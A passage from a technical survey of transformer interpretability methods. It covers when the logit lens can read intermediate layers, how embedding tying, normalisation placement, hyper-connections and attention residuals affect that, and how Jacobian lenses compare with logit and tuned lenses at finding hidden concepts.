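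Tying lets W_U decode an embedding before any block has changed it. If e_t is the shared matrix's row for token t and the input token is x, then without normalisation token t scores e_t · e_x. When all the rows have the same length, x always scores highest, because no other row points in exactly the same direction. When lengths differ, a longer row can score higher than x. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "feline" is (3, 1), the embedding of "cat" scores 1 for "cat" and 3 for "feline". In Arora's measurements, GPT-2's embeddings nearly always decoded to the input token, but GPT-Neo's did not.

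In the readings described so far, models with tied embeddings are not consistently easier to read than untied ones. These readings therefore don't support the explanation that GPT-2 is readable because it is tied, even though tying starts the stream out in directions that W_U can read and the skip path carries them forward.

| Model | Embeddings | What the logit lens gives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tied | reasonable guesses from the middle layers |
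| GPT-Neo | tied | very unlikely tokens before the last layer |
| BLOOM, OPT-125M | tied | the input token in more than half of the layers |
| Qwen3-4B | tied | multiple-choice answers from layer 25 of 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | untied | multiple-choice answers from about layer 18 of 32 |
| Llama-2-13B | untied | pieces of the answer from layer 20 of 40 |

The best-known success of the readout and its worst failures are all in tied models, while two untied Llama models can be read from about the middle layers onward. The gradient argument also implies that tying shouldn't be necessary, since the direct term from W_U reaches every block whether or not the weights are tied.

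Developers of recent models tend to tie the input and output embeddings in small models and untie them in large ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. The Qwen3 family switches from tied to untied between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Tying may even make early layers harder to read. In a tied model, the same direction has to represent both "the current token is 'cat'" and "the next token is 'cat'", so the model must remove the first before W_U can give a sensible prediction. That would account for the readings from BLOOM and OPT. An untied model can use separate directions, and Lopardo and colleagues found that two such models do. The average cosine between a token's input vector and its output row was 0.012 in an untied OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B.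 These values are consistent with a basis shared across the whole network, because the current token and the next token are different pieces of information and can have different directions in the same basis.

The same study compared tied and untied versions of similar models to see which role shapes a shared matrix. After the best linear alignment, the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied version's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. This may be because about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix over the first 1,000 training steps came from its use as the output projection. Multiplying the input side's gradient by five had a small effect in the expected direction, lowering the matrix's similarity to the untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369 and raising its similarity to the input matrix from 0.216 to 0.222. These shifts are weak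 evidence because each setting had only one training run, but the comparison of finished models is clearer.

Lopardo and colleagues also trained tuned lenses on three tied and untied pairs. At the input layer, the lens's divergence from the final prediction was higher in every tied model:

| Tied model | Divergence (bits) | Untied model | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 9.2 | OLMo-1B-0724 | 7.0 |
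| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 | Pythia-2.8B | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | Qwen3-8B | 12 |

They conclude that early layers in tied models are less compatible with the output. But the largest figures are too high for the embeddings alone to explain. Giving all 50,257 of GPT-Neo's tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, and a translator that ignored its input should do better by learning which tokens are common. The limit for Qwen3's larger vocabulary is about 17 bits. The translators for these two models had evidently not finished learning. A translator normally starts out as a plain logit lens, which in a tied model can assign high probability to the wrong next token, so it may just have had more to correct in the same number of steps. The gaps also narrowed by about layer 10, so they are weak evidence about the middle and late layers. A plain logit lens on the two OLMo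 models, which share an architecture but not exactly the same training data, would test the common claim about GPT-2 more directly.

### Normalising before or after the addition

A pre-norm model leaves the running sum intact, so the final normalisation scales all its pieces equally. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* limits its analysis to such models. In a post-norm model, leaving out learned gains and offsets, the update is

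h_(ℓ+1) = (h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)) / s_ℓ

where s_ℓ is the root mean square of the sum in brackets. After three blocks, this gives

h_3 = h_0/(s_0 s_1 s_2) + F_0/(s_0 s_1 s_2) + F_1/(s_1 s_2) + F_2/s_2

The pieces now have different weights, because the embedding and the first output are divided three times and the last output only once. The divisors also vary from token to token. If every block adds a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each s is √2, and ten more blocks shrink an early piece to 1/32 of its size, or 3% of the stream's length. In a pre-norm model whose ten blocks each add a vector as long as that early piece, again at right angles, the piece would still be 30% as long as the stream. The post-norm divisors also weaken the direct term in the gradient, so training pushes early blocks less strongly towards the directions that W_U reads.

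Dividing a vector by a single number doesn't change its direction, but multiplying each coordinate by its own learned gain can. In a pre-norm model, the gain affects only the copy that enters the block, while in a post-norm model it acts on the stream itself. A post-norm model with 12 blocks and two normalisations per block, such as BERT-base, applies 24 gains in a row to every coordinate. If one coordinate's gain were always 1.1 and another's always 0.9, the first would grow almost tenfold and the second would shrink to 8% of its size. A vector that started halfway between the two axes would end up almost on the first one. The gains act as a diagonal matrix on the skip path, so they can stretch or flip the axes but can't move content from one coordinate to another.

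BERT is a post-norm model, and its poor early readings at masked positions are consistent with the algebra. But they can't be attributed to normalisation alone, because BERT also differs from GPT-2 in its training task and has an extra hidden layer before its token scores. Pre-norm doesn't guarantee a good readout either, since GPT-Neo is pre-norm and still reads out poorly. A clean test would train pre-norm and post-norm versions of the same model on the same data.

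Some recent designs normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. OLMo 2 uses h + norm(F(h)), and Gemma 2 normalises the block's input as well. Both leave the skip path unchanged, so the stream is still a plain sum. Lombardo and colleagues found the same three phases in OLMo 2 as in the conventional pre-norm Qwen2.5, so moving the normalisation from the block's input to its output does not seem to affect readability much.

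### Several streams side by side

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the skip path more drastically. Their parallel streams start out as n copies of the embedding. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, write out the update for each stream separately. With x_1 to x_n for the current streams, stream s becomes

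A_s1 x_1 + A_s2 x_2 + … + A_sn x_n + q_s v

where v = F(p_1 x_1 + … + p_n x_n) is the block's output. The p's set how much the block reads from each stream, the q's set how much it writes to each, and the A's mix the streams along the skip path.

Every A, p and q is a single number that multiplies a whole vector. Coordinate 12 of a new stream therefore depends only on coordinate 12 of the old streams and of v, so this mixing can't rotate the basis in the way that would stop the logit lens from working. The block also writes the same v to every stream, so each stream is a weighted sum of the same embedding and block outputs, and only the weights differ. In the original design, the weights could be negative, which would reverse a vector, and they could compound from block to block.

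To prevent this, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, requires the weights in A to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. The model produces such a matrix by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. In models with 27 billion parameters, the largest gain along the skip path was about 3,000 without the constraint and about 1.6 with it. The constrained model's final loss was also 0.021 lower than that of an ordinary single-stream model.

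The constraint has a useful consequence for the readout. Average the update over all the streams. Because each column of A adds up to 1, the mixing cancels, leaving

average(ℓ+1) = average(ℓ) + q̄ v

where q̄ is the average of the q's. This is the ordinary residual update with a scaled output. For example, let two streams be (3, 1) and (1, 2), which read as "cat" and "dog" when the rows of W_U are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% of the other, they become (2.8, 1.1) and (1.2, 1.9). Their average is (2, 1.5) before and after. The average stream is therefore a natural place to apply a logit lens, although the two streams in this example would give different words if read separately.

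No logit-lens readings of a hyper-connected model appear to have been published, but existing studies show how much the choice of stream would matter. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model with 43 layers and four streams. The streams start out identical, but after the first layer the average cosine between them was 0.404. A typical attention or feed-forward part concentrated its reading and writing on about two of the four streams, and the streams it used most changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most of the reading in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 in the second. A lens that followed only one stream would therefore miss much of the computation.

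The mixing mattered mainly in the early layers. Perplexity rose by 41% when Zhao and colleagues stopped all mixing in layers 0 to 21, but by only 1.9% when they stopped it in layers 22 to 42. So for most of its second half, the model carries four nearly separate streams forward, each along an almost ordinary skip path.

Small models look simpler because, in the four-stream models that Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained for *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, one stream came to dominate the reading and writing. From layer 4 onwards, that stream also held most of the features that a crosscoder found. A logit lens on it might work much as it does on an ordinary model.

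*Ablate and Rescue* found more overlap between streams in a 781-million-parameter model. It set two streams to zero at a layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the final prediction this repaired. Restoring one stream repaired between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair. The streams' similarity under a score called CKA was also high for some pairs in the middle layers. But rotating one stream wouldn't change that score, so we can't use it to determine whether the streams use the same directions.

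The output head at the end of a stream also affects the stream. Agarwal and colleagues added parallel streams to ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, and trained it to search documents in two ways, by matching words and by matching meaning. In one version, each task's output head read only its own streams, and in the other, both heads read all of them. The two versions behaved alike until the final layers, where streams with different heads diverged and each task's gradient concentrated on its own streams. The heads' effect on the streams was most visible in these last few layers, which fits the late appearance of readable words in single-stream models, although these heads are not W_U.

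### Layers that choose among earlier outputs

Another recent design gives up the running sum. With Attention Residuals, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes them, layer l receives

a_l = α_(l,0) e + α_(l,1) δ_1 + … + α_(l,l−1) δ_(l−1)

where e is the embedding and the δ's are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights α are positive numbers that add up to 1, and each layer computes its own. In an ordinary pre-norm model every weight would be 1.

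These weights also multiply whole vectors, so they don't mix coordinates. But there is no longer a single vector that grows with depth, so a lens has to read a particular mixture of layer outputs. Suppose one layer wrote (2, 0), for "cat", and another wrote (0, 1), for "dog". A later layer that weights them 0.2 and 0.8 receives (0.4, 0.8), which reads as "dog". If the next layer weights them 0.8 and 0.2, it receives (1.6, 0.2), which reads as "cat", even though neither output has changed.

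The design also changes the direct term in the gradient. If W_U is applied to a mixture of this kind, the direct term for each layer's output is multiplied by that layer's weight in the mixture. When the weight is small, the direct term only weakly trains the layer to produce output that W_U can decode, although later layers may still depend on that output.

To save memory, developers often use a version that sums outputs within groups of layers and lets later layers select from the group totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with groups of four transformer blocks. Within each group, the model still adds outputs in the ordinary way, so nearby blocks still share a short skip path.

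The visible weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model of this type that scored 54% on a task with four possible answers. Blocking access to the embedding reduced accuracy to 23.5%, about chance, and almost all of the drop came from the early feed-forward networks. Blocking the most recently completed group made no difference, although it had 9% to 10% of the weight. A logit lens on these mixtures would mostly show whatever had the most weight, which needn't be what the next layer relies on.

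### Training the middle layers to be readable

Stopping a model's computation early requires readable middle layers, and developers can train for them directly. Some earlier systems attached a separate output module at each exit, and each module could adapt to its own layer's coordinates, as a probe does. *LayerSkip* uses one shared exit for all layers, so their outputs all have to be readable through the same W_U.

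*BitSkip* (2025), which applies this approach to an 85-million-parameter model, gives the formula for the added loss:

w_0 · CE(h_0) + w_1 · CE(h_1) + … + w_(L−1) · CE(h_(L−1))

Here h_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ, counting from 0, and CE(h_ℓ) is the error in predicting the correct token from h_ℓ with the shared output matrix. The weights are proportional to 1/(ℓ + 1), so in this 12-layer model the first layer gets 32% of the total weight and the last gets 2.7%.

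This loss greatly strengthens the pressure towards W_U's directions. The skip path carries a block's output into the vector at every layer from that block on, so the reading at each of those layers adds a direct term to the block's gradient. The first of 12 blocks gets 12 direct terms instead of one. Both methods also skip layers at random during training. Blocks must then work with vectors that some earlier layers haven't updated, which should discourage any block from changing the coordinates in a way that only the next block can undo.

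A model can also have readable parts when its residual stream is not readable. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, by Mark Oskin, trains 12-layer models with 125 million parameters whose feed-forward units behave like simple logical tests. Each unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Training pushes A and B towards 0 or 1.

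The first attempt failed because many units became constant, and only 2% remained useful detectors. The penalty on a number v was v(1 − v), which is zero when v is 0 or 1. Its average equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of v, where μ is the mean. A unit that is always 0 therefore incurs no penalty, and neither does one that switches cleanly between 0 and 1. Adding a penalty for low variance and a learned choice between logical and ordinary units raised the share of useful detectors to 78%. The paper reports language performance on par with that of a conventional model.

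The training constrained what the units detect but not what they write to the stream, and the stream stayed hard to read. In the middle layers, the plain logit lens had an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned linear lens. After "It was the best of times, it was the", the plain lens showed the steps leading to "worst" only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed related words from layer 3.

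Oskin attributes the difference to a rotated basis, but a better readout from a tuned lens doesn't establish that. The individual units also don't fit a single rotation per layer. The plain lens decoded 38.7% of the feed-forward units into a recognisable category of words. With either the plain lens or a learned one, 65.3% were decodable, though giving each unit two chances to pass raises that figure. Some units that were already readable became harder to read through the learned lens, which shouldn't happen if the whole layer had undergone the same rotation.

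In related work that the paper describes, Oskin tied the output of attention heads to the vocabulary to force the vectors they write to match words. This worked poorly because the heads learned to promote common words regardless of the text. Doing so lowers the prediction error a little and makes the output readable, as required, but it carries no information about the context.

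## Measuring the change of coordinates with Jacobians, 2026

A learned linear map reads the middle layers better than W_U does. Researchers often attribute this to a rotated basis, but a map trained to predict the output can also do some of the later blocks' computation. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which obtains the map from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. They use the resulting Jacobian lens mainly to look for unspoken steps in a model's reasoning. The lens's matrices also show how much of a change to the residual stream reaches the output unaltered.

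### The average effect of a small change

Suppose we add a tiny vector to the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The later blocks respond, and the final vector changes at that position and perhaps at later ones. If the added vector is small enough, the change in the final vector is a matrix times the added vector. This matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. It varies from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

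J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(ℓ,t) over texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

They use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data. Each backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer, so a stream with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 passes per sequence. Far fewer sequences would do, since a lens fitted on ten beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding hidden concepts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they study most, they take derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes added noise.

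The readout is

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of h_ℓ with J_ℓᵀu, where u is the token's row of W_U. The logit lens uses u in place of J_ℓᵀu, so the cosine between these two directions is a simple measure of how much the two lenses differ.

### Where the identity comes from

At a single position, block k turns h into h + F_k(h). If D_k is the matrix of derivatives of F_k, a small change v becomes v + D_k v, so the block multiplies the change by I + D_k. For three blocks a, b and c, this gives

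(I + D_c)(I + D_b)(I + D_a) = I + D_a + D_b + D_c + D_bD_a + D_cD_a + D_cD_b + D_cD_bD_a

This is the same split we found in the training gradient, with the identity as the direct route along the skip path. The identity is the same for every text, so averaging doesn't change it, while terms that point different ways in different texts partly cancel. J_ℓᵀu is therefore u plus what remains of the indirect terms after averaging, and comparing it with u shows the balance between the direct and indirect terms in a trained model.

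If a later block rotated the whole stream by R, the product would include R and the lens would correct for the rotation. But J_ℓ can also differ from I when every direction keeps its meaning. Suppose the rows of W_U in a toy model are (1, 0) for "France" and (0, 1) for "Paris", and a later block adds three times the first coordinate to the second. The logit lens reads the stream vector (2, 0.5) as "France". The Jacobian turns it into (2, 6.5), which reads as "Paris". The two coordinates still stand for "France" and "Paris", so J_ℓ differs from I here only because the block looked up a capital.

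If the block does this in only one text out of ten, the averaged matrix turns (2, 0.5) into (2, 1.1), which reads as "France" again. Averaging therefore removes much of the computation specific to certain texts, but keeps what the later blocks do routinely.

Later token positions complicate the matrix further. The skip path at position t′ carries only that position's own vector, so a change at an earlier position can reach t′ only through attention, and the Jacobian between the two positions has no identity term. The procedure that Gurnee and colleagues published adds up the effects at all positions from t onwards, so the first token of a 128-token text contributes one matrix with an identity term and 127 without. (Their formula gives an average instead, but for texts of equal length, averaging over all pairs of positions changes only the matrix's overall scale, which normalisation removes.)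 The matrix may therefore differ greatly from I because later tokens use the information, even if the coordinates have stayed the same.

### The skip path's share before and after training

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides Jacobians for an open 32-layer model at 24 points in its training. At each point, the author multiplied the transposed layer-20 Jacobian by the same 32 random directions. The results from the untrained and fully trained models had a cosine similarity of 0.509. Subtracting the original direction from each result, which removes the identity's contribution, reduced the similarity to 0.008. Nearly all the similarity therefore came from the skip path, which is present before training starts.

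If the learned terms are at right angles to the original direction, a cosine of 0.509 means the identity accounts for at least a quarter of each result's squared length. That is a large share after training, although the learned terms may account for most of the rest. The test used random directions, so the share could differ for W_U's rows.

One version of the same author's code mistakenly took the stream before a block instead of after it, and so computed the Jacobian of the neighbouring layer. Its vectors still had a cosine of 0.96 with those of a published lens. Neighbouring layers' Jacobian vectors for the same words were therefore only about 16° apart, as we would expect if coordinates change slowly or not at all. However, the identity term accounts for part of this agreement, and differences of 16° could add up over many layers.

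### Comparing the lenses by depth

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses at 25 layers of Sonnet 4.5, numbered from 0 to 100 by depth.

| Depth | Cosine between Jacobian and logit-lens vectors | Agreement between the readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | close to 0 | almost none |
| 38 to 58 | rises to about 0.7 | still low |
| 62 to 92 | high | increases steadily |
| last few layers | approaches 1 | nearly complete |

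The agreement in the last layers is partly by construction, because few blocks remain and J_ℓ becomes the identity at the target layer. In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian vectors lie mostly in a small number of dimensions. Rotating the rows of W_U couldn't produce this, because a rotation preserves their lengths and the angles between them. So although these layers look like the strongest evidence for different coordinates, J_ℓ there is not a translation between two complete coordinate systems. More likely, the later blocks respond much more strongly to a few directions than to the rest.

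Those directions may seem dominant partly because of how researchers measure influence. *An exploration of the J-lens* examines Gemma-4-31B, where the final normalisation shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others. Ignoring these differences in scale made a few directions seem to account for nearly all the influence on the output, although they hardly affected the token scores. Even when the differences were included, the strongest early directions mostly had tiny effects spread over rare tokens. The author describes the analysis as only about 30% finished, and its results may not hold for Claude.

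At a cosine of 0.7 in the middle layers, the part of the Jacobian vector perpendicular to W_U's row is about as long as the part along it, which is enough to change which token ranks first.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports a slower rise in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. Random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even at layer 20 the word's own row stands out clearly. This helps explain why Katz and colleagues could often decode gradients into the right token even though most of the gradient had passed through later blocks.

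Gurnee and colleagues also used the CKA score to compare how the Jacobian vectors at each layer are arranged relative to one another. The scores divided the network into an early third, a long middle and a short end. As in the comparison of parallel streams in hyper-connected models, CKA can show that two layers arrange words similarly, but not that they use the same directions.

### What the tuned lens learned in the early layers

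In Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens apparently didn't learn a rotation, as it should have if the early layers held the model's prediction in rotated coordinates. From depth 0 to 33, its token vectors had a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the learned offset, the two lenses gave almost the same probabilities. The learned matrix therefore had little effect, and the tuned lens's advantage came from the offset, which is the same vector for every text.

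This weakens one of the main arguments for a rotated basis. In this model, a tuned lens outperforms the logit lens in the early layers without needing a rotation. This result agrees with the older evidence of a missing constant in GPT-Neo.

However, the result doesn't rule out a rotation, because each translator starts training as the identity and may not have moved far from it. A fully trained translator should be able to complete at least some common pairs, such as "Barack Obama", from the current token, so one whose output doesn't depend on its input is probably undertrained. A better test would start the translators from random rotations and train them for longer.

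### Concepts that the model never writes

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with hidden concepts like this one, covering tasks including two-step facts, planned rhymes, translation, arithmetic and misspelled words. They counted how often each lens ranked the hidden concept among its top tokens at any layer.

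The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two-step facts and word associations and a larger lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on rhymes and associations, where the next token was only a line break or a full stop. On one two-step question, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but only fragments such as "vah" below depth 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from depth 38 onwards.

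A word that can be read from the residual stream may not affect the answer, so they also changed the stream to test for an effect. In the first test, they removed the stream's component along each lens's vector for the hidden concept. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian direction changed the final probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, measured by KL divergence.

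The second test swapped the amounts of two concepts in the stream and left everything else unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the new concept's answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions worked less often in all three models.

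This test has a possible flaw. As the toy example with France and Paris shows, a Jacobian vector can mix a concept with what later blocks compute from it, so the vector for "spider" may contain some of the vector for "8". To check, the team compared swaps of the hidden concept with swaps of the answer. Swaps of the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

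The ranking reversed when the lenses had to match the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens did best, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens did worst, diverging more than the logit lens through most of the network. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the lens isn't designed to anticipate the output. But if J_ℓ only translated the stream into the final coordinates, it should have improved on the logit lens here too. Its worse result is good evidence that much of J_ℓ is not a translation.

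In an informal replication on the smallest GPT-2 model, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the next size up, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The replication's conclusion was that the method fails on GPT-2, but it didn't test hidden concepts, and the results from Claude would lead us to expect this outcome on a next-token test.

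At layer 9 of GPT-2, the smallest model, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places further on, even though it is supposed to capture effects on later tokens. GPT-2 may be too small for the method to be of much use. In a separate informal test on GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity to J_ℓ, which gives the skip path more weight, improved the lens's next-token predictions and at layer 12 made them slightly better than the logit lens's.

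### Later tokens or different coordinates

J_ℓ might help because it corrects for changes of coordinates in later layers, or because it includes effects on later tokens. We can separate these two reasons by restricting the Jacobian to the position where we read the stream, which leaves out the effects on later tokens but keeps the correction. Gurnee and colleagues report that their results were fairly consistent across such variants.

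*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, concludes from the same measurements that the single-position versions only mildly outperformed the logit lens at finding hidden concepts, and that the rest of the gain came from including later tokens. The reviewer adds that, according to the authors, the single-position readings still look better by eye in earlier layers, which the scores may not reflect because they count a concept found at any layer.

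If the reviewer is right, changed coordinates are not the main reason the logit lens misses these concepts. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", well before it has to predict the word. W_U scores candidates for the next token, and "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan". The logit lens may therefore give "basketball" a low score even if every layer represents it in the same direction.

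The reviewer suggests an explanation for why the logit lens ever finds such concepts. On this account, many parts of the network need to use the same direction for "basketball", though any direction would do. Only some of those parts are active in any one text, so training pushes the shared direction in different ways at different times. The push towards W_U's row for the word recurs whenever the model has to predict it, so it adds up while others cancel. This would extend the influence of the gradient's direct term to concepts that the model isn't about to output. The hypothesis is plausible, but neither the paper nor the review tests it.

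### Two directions for one word

Zahedi and colleagues tested the two kinds of direction separately by editing Gemma-3-4B-it. In one experiment, they gave the model prompts ending in lines such as "Q: France / A:" and tried to change its answer by adding a vector to the stream at the last token. The vector pointed in the direction of the new answer word and was as long as the stream vector.

Adding the new word's own row of W_U made that word the top prediction for at least 90% of prompts. This worked at every layer from layer 6, 7 or 8 upwards, depending on the task. The Jacobian direction reached that rate only at layers 22 to 30, and random vectors of the same length produced the new word at most 4% of the time. A vector along W_U's row can therefore pass through more than 25 blocks and still produce the right word. This is strong evidence that later blocks don't rotate or erase those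 directions wholesale, though the added vector was very large. It doesn't show that layer 7 normally uses the same directions in its own computation.

The result reversed when they changed what the model reasons about. At the token "France", they removed the stream's component along the direction for "France" and added twice that amount along the direction for "Japan". The edit succeeded if it made the model answer "Tokyo". They ran a similar test with products and the companies that make them.

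| Edit at the earlier token | Countries and capitals | Products and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Swap along Jacobian directions | 73% | 45% |
| Swap along W_U's rows, same layers | 2% | 16% |
| Copy the whole vector from another prompt | 99% | 95% |

In the same middle layers, W_U's row for "Japan" makes the model output that word at the current position, while the Jacobian direction for "Japan" affects what the model can compute from the country at later positions. These are different pieces of information, like the current and next tokens in an untied model, so a shared basis can represent them in different directions. A low cosine between the two directions therefore doesn't mean that the meaning of either has changed with depth.

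Two-step questions gave a similar result. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Jacobian lens ranked "Texas" among its top five words at the "Dallas" token from layer 6, though its top word was still "Dallas". Across 25 questions about American cities, the state first reached the top five at a median of layer 7 with the Jacobian lens and layer 22 with the logit lens. Swapping the state for another at layer 21 made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of pairs when the swap used the Jacobian directions, and in 38% when it used W_U's rows. The model therefore uses some information in its middle layers that the logit lens misses.

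Readable words can also be irrelevant to the answer. "Texas" later appeared at the last token too, but swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs.

The averaging also causes failures. On antonyms and English–French translation, Jacobian swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time, while copying the whole vector worked for 80% to 88% of pairs. The words with the most dictionary senses were the hardest to find at their own tokens. A name has about the same effect in most texts, but the effect of a word such as "flat" depends on its sense, so an average over texts can lose it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a workaround that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and then combines the Jacobians.

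### Other open models

The reviewer's team fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 texts. They confirmed the results on misspelled words and on both reading and editing in translation. Word associations scored poorly, but the team counts that test as a success because relevant words ranked high and only one answer was accepted. They could not confirm the results on rhyme planning and arithmetic, and think a weaker model or their own mistakes could explain this.

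Their result on two-step facts in Qwen was weaker than it first looked, because swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden concept. The Jacobian vector for a country might therefore have worked partly because it resembles the one for its capital. The team suspects the questions were too easy, because they used pairs such as France and Paris that are related in a simple linear way. The division into stages was also less clear in Qwen than in Claude, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

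*J-Space* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to a small pretrained Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. *J-Space* explains that early readings can be gibberish because the final decoder uses "the wrong coordinate system". This example alone can't establish that, since the logit lens could also have ranked the word low because the model wasn't about to output it.

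The Jacobian lens itself may cause some of the poor readings near the start of a network. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests a modified version that found more hidden concepts in every model except the smallest ones, including in the first half of the layers. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some concepts are therefore present in layers where the original lens misses them, so noisy readings from that lens don't prove that a layer holds nothing readable.

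### Expanding the decoder instead of the blocks

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses derivatives differently. If every block were linear, multiplying out the product of (I + D_k) would split the network exactly into the 2^L paths that Veit and colleagues described in image networks. Real blocks aren't linear, so the paper approximates each one with a jet, a Taylor expansion that keeps terms up to a chosen order. The approximation leaves a remainder that doesn't necessarily shrink at higher orders.

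In this framework, the logit lens is the zeroth-order approximation of the decoder (the final normalisation and W_U). It approximates the decoder's output at the final vector h_L by its output at h_ℓ. This requires no assumption about coordinates, but the approximation may be very poor when h_L is far from h_ℓ.

The first-order version adds the decoder's derivative at h_ℓ times the difference h_L − h_ℓ. Chen and colleagues found that higher-order versions gave more meaningful words on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the plain logit lens fails. They suggest these versions capture indirect effects of early layers that the logit lens misses.

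There is a simpler reason to expect an improvement. The difference h_L − h_ℓ is everything that the later blocks wrote. For RMSNorm without its gains, the first-order readout works out as

W_U · √d (h_ℓ + x_⊥) / ‖h_ℓ‖

where d is the number of coordinates and x_⊥ is the part of h_L − h_ℓ at right angles to h_ℓ. In a toy model with rows (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", suppose h_ℓ is (2, 0) and later blocks add (−1, 3). The final vector, (1, 3), reads as "dog". The first-order lens uses (2, 3), up to scale, and also gives "dog", although h_ℓ contained nothing along that direction. GPT-Neo's LayerNorm gives a similar result after subtracting the mean. The better readings on GPT-Neo therefore don't show that its middle layers already held those words in other coordinates.
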